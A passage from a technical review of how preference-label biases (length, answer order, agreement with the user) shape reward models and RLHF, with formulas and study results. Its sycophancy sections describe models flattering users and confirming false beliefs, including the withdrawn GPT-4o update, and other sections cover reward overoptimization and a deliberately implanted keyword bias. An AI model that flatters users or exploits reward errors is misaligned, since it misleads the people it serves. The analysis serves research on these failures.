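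Some of the preference for longer answers has little to do with quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than losing ones, and that answers with higher Bradley–Terry scores tended to do worse on the criteria most important for safety. Language-model judges also favor length in ways that human voters don't. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) found that adjusting a judge's verdicts for length raised one automated benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

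### Early evidence from reward models

Researchers noticed early that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly treated this as a quirk of the optimizer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it to the reward model. They trained reward models on three datasets and then optimized a language model with 7 billion parameters against each. The lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

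| | WebGPT (questions, human labels) | Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | RLCD (conversations, synthetic labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

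To estimate the last row, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, answers from before and after training overlapped little in length, so the 2% is a rough estimate. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the base policy, the figure was 15%.

A small majority for longer answers in the WebGPT labels can produce such a high correlation because the correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, not how large the length bonus is. How closely they follow length depends on what else the reward model has learned. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human label in only 61.5% of test pairs, so it probably had few other strong signals. Singhal and colleagues also found that the reward model's most confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including those that were wrong.

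Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Against the answers from before training, the resulting models won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while the models trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favored length, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight answers from the model before training won only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though these answers were about as long as those of the length-trained model or longer. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the base policy ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

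Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provided early evidence of extrapolation beyond the pool. They trained five reward models to score summaries of Reddit posts, each built on a language model pretrained with a different random seed. In the labeled data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Optimizing against the average of the five reward models doubled the length of the summaries, making them far longer than those in the data. Averaging helps when the reward models make different mistakes, but here all five favored greater length, even at lengths beyond those in the labeled data. Whether summaries grow or shrink depends on the training signal. When they instead rewarded summaries for agreeing with the source document, the summaries got shorter and contained fewer numbers.

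### Length growth since 2025

Repeated rounds of training can lengthen answers further. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose answers averaged 901 characters. Training on a fixed preference dataset raised the average to 1,409. In each of four further rounds, the language model wrote new pairs of answers, a reward model labeled them, and the language model trained on the labels. After the last round, answers averaged 1,709 characters. When the labels came instead from the language model's own implied preferences, the average was 2,412. Both methods also improved the language model's win rate after an adjustment for length, so the added text wasn't all padding.

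A fixed bonus for the longer answer would let answers keep growing from one round to the next. The longest answers in each new pool would get the full bonus however long they already were, because their rivals would have grown too. Growth would stop only when the loss in quality from further length outweighed the bonus, or when answers reached another constraint, such as a length limit. Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this directly, because it didn't measure how the labels depended on the length difference in each round.

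Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that newer models and reward models still show the effect. They trained two Qwen3 models against a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard reinforcement learning method. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens for Qwen3-8B and from 1,139 to 2,374 for Qwen3-4B. Scores rose too, from 77.2 to 90.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 66.6 to 85.8 for Qwen3-4B.

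The larger model didn't need the extra length for this improvement. When Li and colleagues scaled down the reward of answers that were long compared with others to the same prompt, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8. Part of the smaller model's gain under standard training may also come from the judge's bias toward longer answers, because Arena-Hard-Auto scores weren't adjusted for length. On AlpacaEval, which does adjust for length, the smaller model's win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9% while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's bias.

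Some recent reward models are biased against longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171) and a correct answer that a language model had made wordier (477). A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was wordy. An older model did no better than chance with the shorter correct answers but usually picked the wordy ones. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues argue that this can overcorrect.

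Reward model scores also correlate less with length than they did in 2023. Across the five reward models, the correlation between reward and length among 64 answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value on AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' groups of eight answers. The studies used different prompts and models, so the comparison shows only the rough size of the change.

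These results are hard to reconcile because Li and colleagues used a reward model that Fein and colleagues list as overcorrected. It penalized wordy answers to math problems, yet optimization against it doubled the length of chat answers. Its preference may depend on the prompt. A short calculation gains little from more words, while a chat answer can gain examples, caveats and extra sections that the reward model scores highly. In a separate test on a broad benchmark, its rewards still had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. Strong optimization can also turn a weak average preference for length into a large change, so a low correlation among ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that length will remain stable.

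### Longer answers are often better

Judges may favor long answers because they contain more useful information. If so, a reward model that scores length highly has learned a real sign of quality rather than a bias. Some evidence supports this, especially for prompts where people want detail.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured what models leave out when told that the user prefers short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median fell from 530 words to 152, and its share of critical items from 96% to 89%. Most of the loss came from the answers being shorter, but it was proportionally much smaller than the cut in length. Gemini's short answers had less than a fifth of the words but about four fifths as many critical items, because the model dropped optional material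 first. A fixed reward per word would therefore undervalue the first hundred words of an answer and overvalue the last hundred.

Even when research reports are already long, longer ones seem to score higher. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) used detailed lists of criteria to grade reports by ChatGPT and Gemini research agents. The reports averaged more than 6,000 words, and their length generally correlated with their scores at about 0.20 to 0.28. The paper attributes this to longer reports covering more of the criteria, not to graders liking verbosity.

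*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, found that length carried more weight in participants' ratings than any other measured feature. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% asked for a shorter or more concise one. Those who more often asked for shorter responses gave length less weight in their ratings of other conversations. This suggests that the preference for length is at least partly genuine and differs from person to person.

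*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students showed less understanding and more renewed confusion after longer replies from an AI tutor. Replies that elaborated on an idea concretely were associated with better understanding, even after accounting for length. The study didn't vary length experimentally, and the tutor may have written more when a student was already struggling, so the longer replies might not have caused the confusion.

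The value of length can differ between prompts, which can mislead a reward model even if the judges are unbiased. Suppose an extra 100 words are worth 0.4 on the half of prompts where people want detail and −0.2 on the half where they want a quick answer. With a single value for length, a reward model would learn about +0.1 and reward padding on every prompt that calls for brevity. A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn separate values, but only if the training data let it tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

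### Why comparisons can't separate quality from bias

Take the judge who adds γ per word, and suppose that we have collected unlimited comparisons and know every pair's win rate exactly. For any number k, we can replace each answer's quality r_i with r_i + kℓ_i and the judge's bias γ with γ − k. The log-odds become

(r_i + kℓ_i) − (r_j + kℓ_j) + (γ − k)(ℓ_i − ℓ_j) = r_i − r_j + γ(ℓ_i − ℓ_j),

which are the same as before. An extra 100 words might add 0.25 of real quality under unbiased judges, or they might add nothing under judges with a bias of 0.25 per 100 words. Both accounts predict the same verdict on every pair.

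Adding a length term to the fit, as *Skewed Score* does, doesn't by itself separate bias from quality. The length coefficient measures bias only if the other terms account for every way in which longer answers are better. If they don't, removing the length term also removes some real quality. Using people as the standard has a similar limit. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, models favor length 4.7 points more than people do, but people's own 60.2% could be any mixture of good judgment and bias.

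A fixed bonus for the longer answer would be easier to identify than a gradual preference for length, because only the fixed bonus makes the win rate jump as soon as one answer is longer. One extra word can hardly make an answer much better, so if the longer answer wins 62% of pairs that differ by one word, the judge is responding to length itself. Mikhailov and colleagues' results for pairs of similar length give no sign of a jump beyond any that people also show.

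The remaining option is to change an answer's length and ask judges again. *JudgmentBench* tried this by generating new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the excellent ones, then bringing back annotators to rejudge pairs they had seen before. This still didn't isolate the bias because, according to the paper, longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to reach a word count may change its quality in other ways.

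## Agreement with the user, and what optimization does to each kind of error

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with what the user believes, even when the belief is false. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that the answer is probably yes. A sycophantic answer confirms the guess instead of explaining that muscle can't turn into fat. The context is the belief stated in the prompt, and the feature judges may favor is agreement with it.

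The order of two answers never reaches the reward model, but the user's belief does, because it is part of the prompt. This can turn an effect that would otherwise be noise into a shift in the learned reward. Suppose judges add 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer agrees with the user, and half of the users who ask about muscle guess yes while the other half guess no. If the guesses weren't in the reward model's input, the effect would help the correct answer as often as it hurt it, and would only shrink the gap between the two answers' scores. Because the guesses are in the input, the reward model can predict the judges better by scoring agreement 0.5 higher, whatever the user guessed. A dataset that covers both sides of an issue can therefore still teach a reward model that agreement is good, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

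Judges might favor agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they did not test this. Users who rate a chatbot's replies to their own questions are in that position. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Tests with a small number of users had gone well before the release, but they also measured what users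 liked, so they were unlikely to expose a bias toward pleasing users.

### How optimization changes the mix of answers

Reinforcement learning looks for the distribution of answers π that maximizes

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the second term is the penalty for moving away from the base policy, π_base. A larger β makes this penalty smaller, so β is the optimization strength. For each prompt, the best distribution is

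π_β(y) = π_base(y) × e^{βr(y)} / Z.

The formula multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer y by e^{βr(y)}. Z is the average of e^{βr} over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. To see that no other distribution does better, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

(ln Z)/β − KL(π ‖ π_β)/β.

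Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π_β. Real training only approximates this solution.

Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers have some feature, and the reward model scores them 0.47 too high. This is the bonus fitted in the earlier example, where an answer gained 1 more than its rival from coming first and judges preferred it only 62% of the time. If answers with and without the feature are otherwise equally good, optimization multiplies the odds of the feature by e^{0.47β}. Its share rises from 20% to 29% at β = 1, to 72% at β = 5 and to 96% at β = 10.

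Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation. Let g be any measure of behavior, such as 1 for an answer that agrees with a false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

average of g after optimization − average of g before = Cov(g, e^{βr}) / Z,

where the covariance is over the base policy's answers. A behavior becomes more common exactly when it goes with high values of e^{βr}. For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change equals

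p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where p is the behavior's share under the base policy, m₁ is the average of e^{βr} among answers that show it, and m₀ is the average among the rest.

If the base policy almost never agrees with false beliefs, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification then effectively disappears, but this holds only for weak optimization. With a bonus of 0.47, a behavior found in 0.1% of answers rises to 0.16% at β = 1 and to 9.9% at β = 10.

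For small β, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r), so its direction depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. For large β, the answers with the highest rewards matter most, and the direction can reverse. Suppose half of the base policy's answers agree with the user and all have a reward of 1. Of the correcting answers, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3, for an average of 0.3. At β = 0.5, the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 55% because their average reward is higher. It falls to 48% at β = 1 and 15% at β = 2, because optimization increasingly favors the corrections with a reward of 3. A few flattering answers with very high rewards would have the opposite effect.

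Best-of-N obeys a similar formula. If U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the average of g changes by

N × Cov(g, U^{N−1}).

The power arises because a sampled answer wins only if it beats all N − 1 others. With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile beats the other 15 about 21% of the time, and an answer at the median about 0.003% of the time. Only the rank of an answer's reward matters, so the effect of a bonus depends on its size relative to the spread of the other scores. If scores without the bonus are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.47 raises the feature's share from 20% to about 35% with N = 16 and to about 53% with N = 1,000.

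### From labels to a reward for agreement

These formulas take the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues trace it back to the labels using mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. Their statistic B is the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry form, the learned reward reproduces the log-odds of every pair, so B equals the average learned score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. A positive B then means that weak optimization makes the language model more sycophantic.

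Because B averages log-odds rather than win rates, judges can prefer the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs while B is negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 65% of the time, and the other 10% endorse something so harmful that they win only once in 1,000 comparisons. Judges then favor agreement 58.5% of the time. The typical agreeing answer has log-odds of 0.62 and the harmful ones have −6.91, so B is

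0.9 × 0.62 − 0.1 × 6.91 = −0.13.

The learned reward penalizes agreement on average.

This exception offers little protection, because even mild optimization reverses it. In the example, agreement becomes less common only while β is below about 0.06. Beyond that, the harmful answers have mostly lost their influence on the average, and the typical agreeing answer still scores 0.62 above every correction. If 20% of the base policy's answers agree with the user, 29% do at β = 1. The exception is also implausible when the majority is large, because for agreement to win 90% of mixed pairs in a construction like this one, the harmful answers would need log-odds below −40.

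When the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry form, B can have the wrong sign for another reason. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32, but the fitted scores average 0.07 lower for agreeing answers. They also show how large B has to be to rule this out. If the fit's predicted win rates for mixed pairs are off by 3 percentage points on average, and all true and predicted win rates lie between 10% and 90%, a B above 0.33 guarantees a reward for agreement.

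### How often reward models favor agreement

To measure the tilt in real reward models, Shapira and colleagues used prompts from SycophancyEval, a benchmark of factual questions in which the user states an opinion or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they sampled 128 answers from a language model, 64 with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

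The reward models therefore favored correction on most prompts, but users can still be misled on the rest. Optimization works on each prompt separately, so it can make a model more accurate on two thirds of the prompts and more sycophantic on the other third. Shapira and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts according to whether agreement or correction scored higher. They then applied best-of-N to a different language model, using the same reward model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others. Because the split came from another model's answers, the result could have contradicted the theory. They also found that the second model was more sycophantic over all the prompts after reinforcement learning than before it.

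The 30–40% may not measure a preference for agreement alone. The two sets of instructions also produce different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so a reward model that gives higher scores to encouraging language could appear to favor agreement. In one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so a higher score for agreement there would not be a mistake. The figure also gives only the share of prompts that have a tilt, not the size of the tilt, which determines how much optimization a developer can safely apply, as the formulas above show.

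If the tilt is known, a developer can cancel it. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest correction that keeps agreement from rising above its base rate is to subtract a penalty of ln(m₁/m₀)/β from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The penalty generally changes with β, but for a uniform bonus of 0.47 it is 0.47 at every β. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors.

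### What optimization does to a flattened reward

If noise shrinks every score gap by the same factor κ, the optimizer works with κr in place of r and multiplies each answer's probability by e^{βκr}. Training at strength β on the flattened reward is therefore the same as training at strength κβ on the true one. With κ = 0.75, developers can undo the flattening by making β a third larger. Noise and a shift have very different effects on a feature that starts in 20% of answers:

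| Feature | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly worth 0.47, no noise | 29% | 72% | 96% |
| Truly worth 0.47, flattened by κ = 0.75 | 26% | 59% | 89% |
| Worth nothing, noise only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Worth nothing, shift of 0.47 | 29% | 72% | 96% |

A shift makes a useless feature spread exactly as if it were useful, while noise only slows the spread of useful features. Raising β to make up for flattening also strengthens any shift in the same reward. For example, going from β = 5 to 6.7 would raise the last row's share from 72% to 85%.

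Best-of-N doesn't need even this adjustment. Its choices stay the same under the uneven flattening that order bias causes, as long as the fitted reward ranks the answers in the same order. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to uneven flattening. For the judge who went by position alone in a quarter of trials, true gaps of 4 and 8 became fitted gaps of 1.83 and 1.94. At β = 1, optimizing the true reward would multiply the odds of the better of those two answers over the other by e⁴, or about 55, while optimizing the fitted reward multiplies them by only 1.12.

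Nishimori and colleagues proved that if a reward ranks every pair of answers correctly, optimizing it at any strength β gives a higher average true reward than the base policy has. The proof assumes that the answers are not all equally good and that the base policy gives each one some probability. The covariance formula gives a short argument. Let g be the true reward and r the learned one. For any two answers, the one with the higher g also has the higher e^{βr}, so the product of the differences in g and in e^{βr} is never negative. The covariance is half the average of this product over random pairs, so it is positive under the assumptions above.

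Learning a reward that ranks answers correctly is harder. It is not enough for the majority to prefer the better answer in every pair. The earlier example with answers a, b and c meets that condition, yet the Bradley–Terry fit scored b above a. Nishimori and colleagues also offer a theorem that the condition is enough for a broad class of training losses, including the standard one. For the standard loss, the theorem holds if the labels also follow the Bradley–Terry form.

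### Errors that limited data leave behind

The comparison so far assumes unlimited labels. With limited labels, even pure noise leaves errors in the learned reward, and some of them correlate with features of the answers by chance. Suppose a useless feature appears in one answer of each of 100 otherwise even pairs. Its estimated bonus has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2, so a bonus of that size could easily arise by chance. At β = 10, it would raise the share of answers with the feature from 20% to 65%. If the answers have 1,000 such features, the largest accidental bonus will be about 0.65, and optimization will favor that feature most.

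More labels shrink these errors. With 10,000 pairs per feature instead of 100, the largest of the 1,000 accidental bonuses falls to about 0.065, which raises a 20% share to only 32% at β = 10. More labels do not reduce a shift of 0.47.

Flattening makes accidental errors more harmful because it shrinks the real score gaps while the errors stay about as large. If random flips of 40% of the labels cut κ to 0.2 near a tie, restoring the original effect of a real feature takes five times the β, which also multiplies the effect of every accidental bonus. A change in κ is therefore exactly equivalent to a change in β only when the reward has no such errors. Pan and colleagues describe the same danger less formally, arguing that reward models memorize patterns in wrong labels and that the language model then exploits those patterns to score higher without writing better answers.

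At some point during optimization, the true reward starts to fall while the learned reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Where the errors lie affects how soon this happens. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this in a toy model with a few possible outputs. When the learned reward overrated poor outputs that the base policy rarely produced, optimization first raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, because the learned reward also favored some good outputs. Stronger optimization then shifted the policy toward the poor outputs, and the true reward fell to 0.40. When the largest error was on an output that the base policy already produced often, the true reward fell from the start. The largest error was 0.9 in both cases. Accidental errors are probably more common among rare answers, which have few labels, so moderate optimization can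 be safe even when strong optimization isn't.

Averaging several reward models can remove errors that differ between them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports tests of this with 25% and 35% label noise. Single reward models were overoptimized, but with ensembles the true reward stayed close to its best value through 10,000 training steps. Averaging doesn't remove errors the models share, such as the preference for longer summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Models trained on the same labels can also share accidental errors from them, so collecting new labels is a more general remedy.

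Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyzed how much label noise DPO and related methods can tolerate. In their model, the data form two clusters with opposite preferences, and each label has the same chance of being flipped. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model's error rate on new pairs stays close to zero even when almost half of the labels are wrong. The flip rate only has to stay below 50% by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln N / N), where N is the number of labels. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 labels makes the margin about eight times smaller. When the clusters are closer together, training needs many more labels. The guarantee holds only for a limited amount of training, but developers often limit training anyway to avoid memorizing individual labels. It also covers only new pairs of the same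 kind, so it doesn't ensure accuracy on the unusual answers that strong optimization finds.

### How much true reward noisy labels can buy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the most detailed recent experiment on noise and optimization. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, used them to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They used the small models either to pick the best answer from as many as 8,192, or to reweight the answers by e^{βr}, where r is the small model's score and β sets the strength of optimization. For each number of labels, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any optimization strength.

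In one version of the experiment, the label always favored the answer with the higher true score. In another, the labels came from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. In both versions, the peak true reward grew approximately as √(ln M), where M is the number of labels. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation without noise and 95% to 96% with it. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noisy results fit slightly less well because averaging out noise takes more comparisons.

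The experiment supports the view that noise costs labels rather than leading the optimizer astray, but the returns on those labels diminish quickly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gain that applies with or without noise:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence from the base policy, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the bound, so they recommend increasing K only in proportion to ln(pM). The proof assumes normally distributed rewards. The real reward distributions they examined were somewhat skewed, but the predicted growth still fit well.

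A label that contradicts the true scores does not necessarily harm the fit. The noisy labels here came from the Bradley–Terry formula at temperature 1, so a reward model with enough data and capacity would recover the true gaps without flattening, even though a third of the labels favored the worse answer. The experiment contained no shift, because both kinds of label depended only on the true scores. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

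### A bias that comes with quality

Optimization can also amplify a feature that no judge favors, if the language model's better answers tend to have it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee built such a case on purpose in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote good answers that mentioned AI about half of the time and poor answers that didn't mention AI the rest of the time. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a labeled pair.

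Between answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.2% of the pairs it labeled, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human labels had a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored answers with the keyword higher in 76.9% of new pairs with otherwise similar content, by 0.61 on average. Optimizing against this reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%. DPO had the same result, and best-of-16 raised the share from 20% to 60%.

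The judges picked the better answer, so the labels were correct, but the labels couldn't show which of the answer's properties made it better. The same ambiguity makes it hard to separate length from quality. When Hahm and colleagues made the answers with and without the keyword about equally good, best-of-N no longer increased the keyword's share. When the answers with the keyword were only slightly better, the share still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. In another test, they mixed pairs that favored the keyword into ordinary preference data, and a mix with 5% such pairs was enough to amplify the keyword.

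Using a reward model without the bias didn't solve the problem. Four independent reward models preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar, but best-of-N with each of them still increased the keyword's share. The covariance formula explains why. Among the language model's own answers, the keyword was correlated with quality and therefore with high reward, even though no reward model gave it a bonus. The selected answers really are better, so the reward isn't the source of the problem. The remedy is a language model that can write good answers without the keyword. If the reward model has learned the bonus, however, the bias can spread to other language models. Training against such a reward raised the keyword's share from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B, two models whose own answers lacked the correlation between keyword and quality.

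Repeated rounds of labeling eventually helped. By the fifth round, many of the new pairs mentioned AI in both answers, so the labels carried less information about the keyword, and the share of answers containing it grew much more slowly. Quality also improved more slowly in that round. Three reward models designed to resist such exploitation either failed to stop the keyword from spreading or lost much of the improvement in quality.

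Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces such a link by itself. Agreement with the user could be a natural example. People are often right about what they tell a chatbot, so the better answer often agrees with them, and a reward model could learn to favor agreement even from judges who care only about accuracy. It would then give agreement the same bonus when the user is wrong, unless the data contain enough prompts with false beliefs for it to learn the difference.

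## How to tell which kind of effect a dataset contains

A 60% win rate can come from a small difference in quality, a large difference hidden by noise, or a context effect that consistently favors one answer. The usual training record holds only a prompt, two answers and the winner, which is rarely enough to tell these causes apart. Developers also need data such as the position of each answer, repeated judgments of the same pair, or judgments of answers they have edited.

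| Effect | Symmetric for a given pair? | What the Bradley–Terry fit does | Do more labels help? | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A judge that favors the first answer, with the order randomized* | Yes | Shrinks score gaps, small ones most | Yes, if the judge's verdicts vary | Swapping the order |
| *A first-answer preference that depends on the answers*, shared by both answers in a pair | Yes | Shrinks some gaps more than others, which can misrank features | Only for the order within a pair | Swapping the order, separately for each kind of pair |
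| The same preference, larger for one answer | No | Adds half the difference to the score | No | Position-by-feature interaction |
| *Near-copies and decoys among the answers shown*: two related answers | No, but it only multiplies their gap | Enlarges their gap, which can misrank them against other answers | No | Direct against chained odds |
| Decoys | Only if they help both answers equally often | Shrinks the gap if symmetric, otherwise adds a bonus | Only if symmetric | Odds with and without the third answer |
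| *Being longer than the other answer* | No | Adds a bonus for length | No | Edited answers |
| *Agreement with the user, and what optimization does to each kind of error* | No, for a given prompt | Adds a bonus for agreement | No | Edited prompts |

### Swapping the order

Suppose a judge sees a pair in both orders, with order bias b and independent verdicts. The first position wins both times with probability σ(Δ + b)σ(−Δ + b), and the second position wins both times with probability σ(−Δ − b)σ(Δ − b). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, dividing one by the other gives

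P(first position wins twice) / P(second position wins twice) = e^{2b}.

The score gap cancels, so developers can pool pairs of any quality and estimate b from two counts. In the summary comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose the first summary in both orders 27 times and the second in both orders 273 times. Half the logarithm of 27/273 is −1.16, close to the −1.1 from their full model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's counts of 38 and 68 give −0.29, compared with −0.2 from the full model. Claude Haiku 4.5's counts of 1 and 794 show a very strong bias but are too lopsided to estimate its size reliably.

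The gap Δ can be estimated from the pairs in which the same answer won twice. The ratio of double wins for i to double wins for j is e^{2Δ}, so order bias does not shrink this estimate.

If the two answers gain different amounts from coming first, the two ratios become e^{b_i + b_j} and e^{2Δ + b_i − b_j}. The first depends only on the sum of the gains, while the second combines their difference with the quality gap Δ. Swapping the order of the answers therefore measures the size of an order effect but not whether it favors one kind of answer.

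Balancing the order doesn't guarantee better judgments. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that pick a score from a printed list, and varied the order of the list. With ten judgments per item, judges agreed with people detectably better under balanced orders than under a fixed order in 8 of 12 tests, mostly for the judges with the strongest position bias. The other four tests were inconclusive.

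### Adding an order term

If the dataset records which answer came first, developers can estimate b without judging every pair twice. Davidson and Beaver proposed the standard model in 1977:

log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j + b·x_ij,

where x_ij is 1 if i came first and −1 if j did. For the earlier judge with b = ln 3 and a true gap of 1, the better answer's log-odds are 2.1 from the favored position and −0.1 from the other. Their average is the true gap, and half their difference is b, whereas a fit that pools the two orders gives 0.77.

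*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that this form, unlike adding a fixed amount to the win probability, makes the size of the order effect independent of the scores, so researchers can set priors for the two separately. In the classical approach to ties, coming first multiplies an answer's odds and leaves the weight of a tie unchanged. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that if position instead changes which answer wins but not how often judges declare a tie, the likelihood is no longer concave, so a fitting procedure may stop at the wrong solution.

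Other recorded factors can enter the model too. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, assume that worker k judges by content with probability a_k and otherwise reacts to known irrelevant factors, such as position or page design:

P(i beats j) = a_k σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − a_k) σ(w_k · x_ij).

Here x_ij lists how the two items differ on those factors, and w_k is worker k's reaction to each factor. The judge who sometimes chooses by position alone is a special case of this model. The researchers tested the model on 13,856 judgments of which of two passages was harder to read, and added simulated workers who always chose the first passage. Of the methods compared, only theirs stayed stable as the number of simulated workers rose to match the 624 real ones.

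The model did less well with two kinds of bias at once. When researchers added workers who always chose the left page and others who always chose the search engine Yandex to a comparison of search results, a simpler model that estimates only each worker's reliability was more stable. In a simulation, the model recovered the true scores, and so the ranking, more accurately than the reactions to irrelevant factors, with correlations of 0.92 and about 0.5.

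### Letting the order effect depend on a feature

To find out whether coming first helps some answers more than others, developers can let the order term vary with a feature f, which is 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest:

log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j + x_ij[b + c(f_i + f_j)/2].

If answers with the feature gain b + c from coming first and the others gain b, the fitted score of an answer with the feature contains an extra c/2, even when the order is randomized.

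Estimating c requires pairs in which both answers have the feature or neither does. In mixed pairs, where only one answer has it, f_i + f_j is always 1, so c and b can't be separated. GPT-4o-mini's choices between mixed-gender résumés therefore have two possible explanations, which same-gender pairs would distinguish. If a woman's name adds the same amount in either position, the model should choose the first of two women 17.5% of the time, and the first of two men equally often. If the name matters only in the first position, the rates should be 40.6% for two women and 6.2% for two men.

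Real quality does not depend on position, so a nonzero c means that at least part of the feature's effect is bias. It doesn't show which position gives the right value. If the name is worth 2.34 in the first position and nothing in the second, the balanced fit gives 1.17, which is too high if the true value is 0 and too low if it is 2.34. Even if c is zero, the effect may be biased, because judges may give the feature the same undeserved bonus in both positions.

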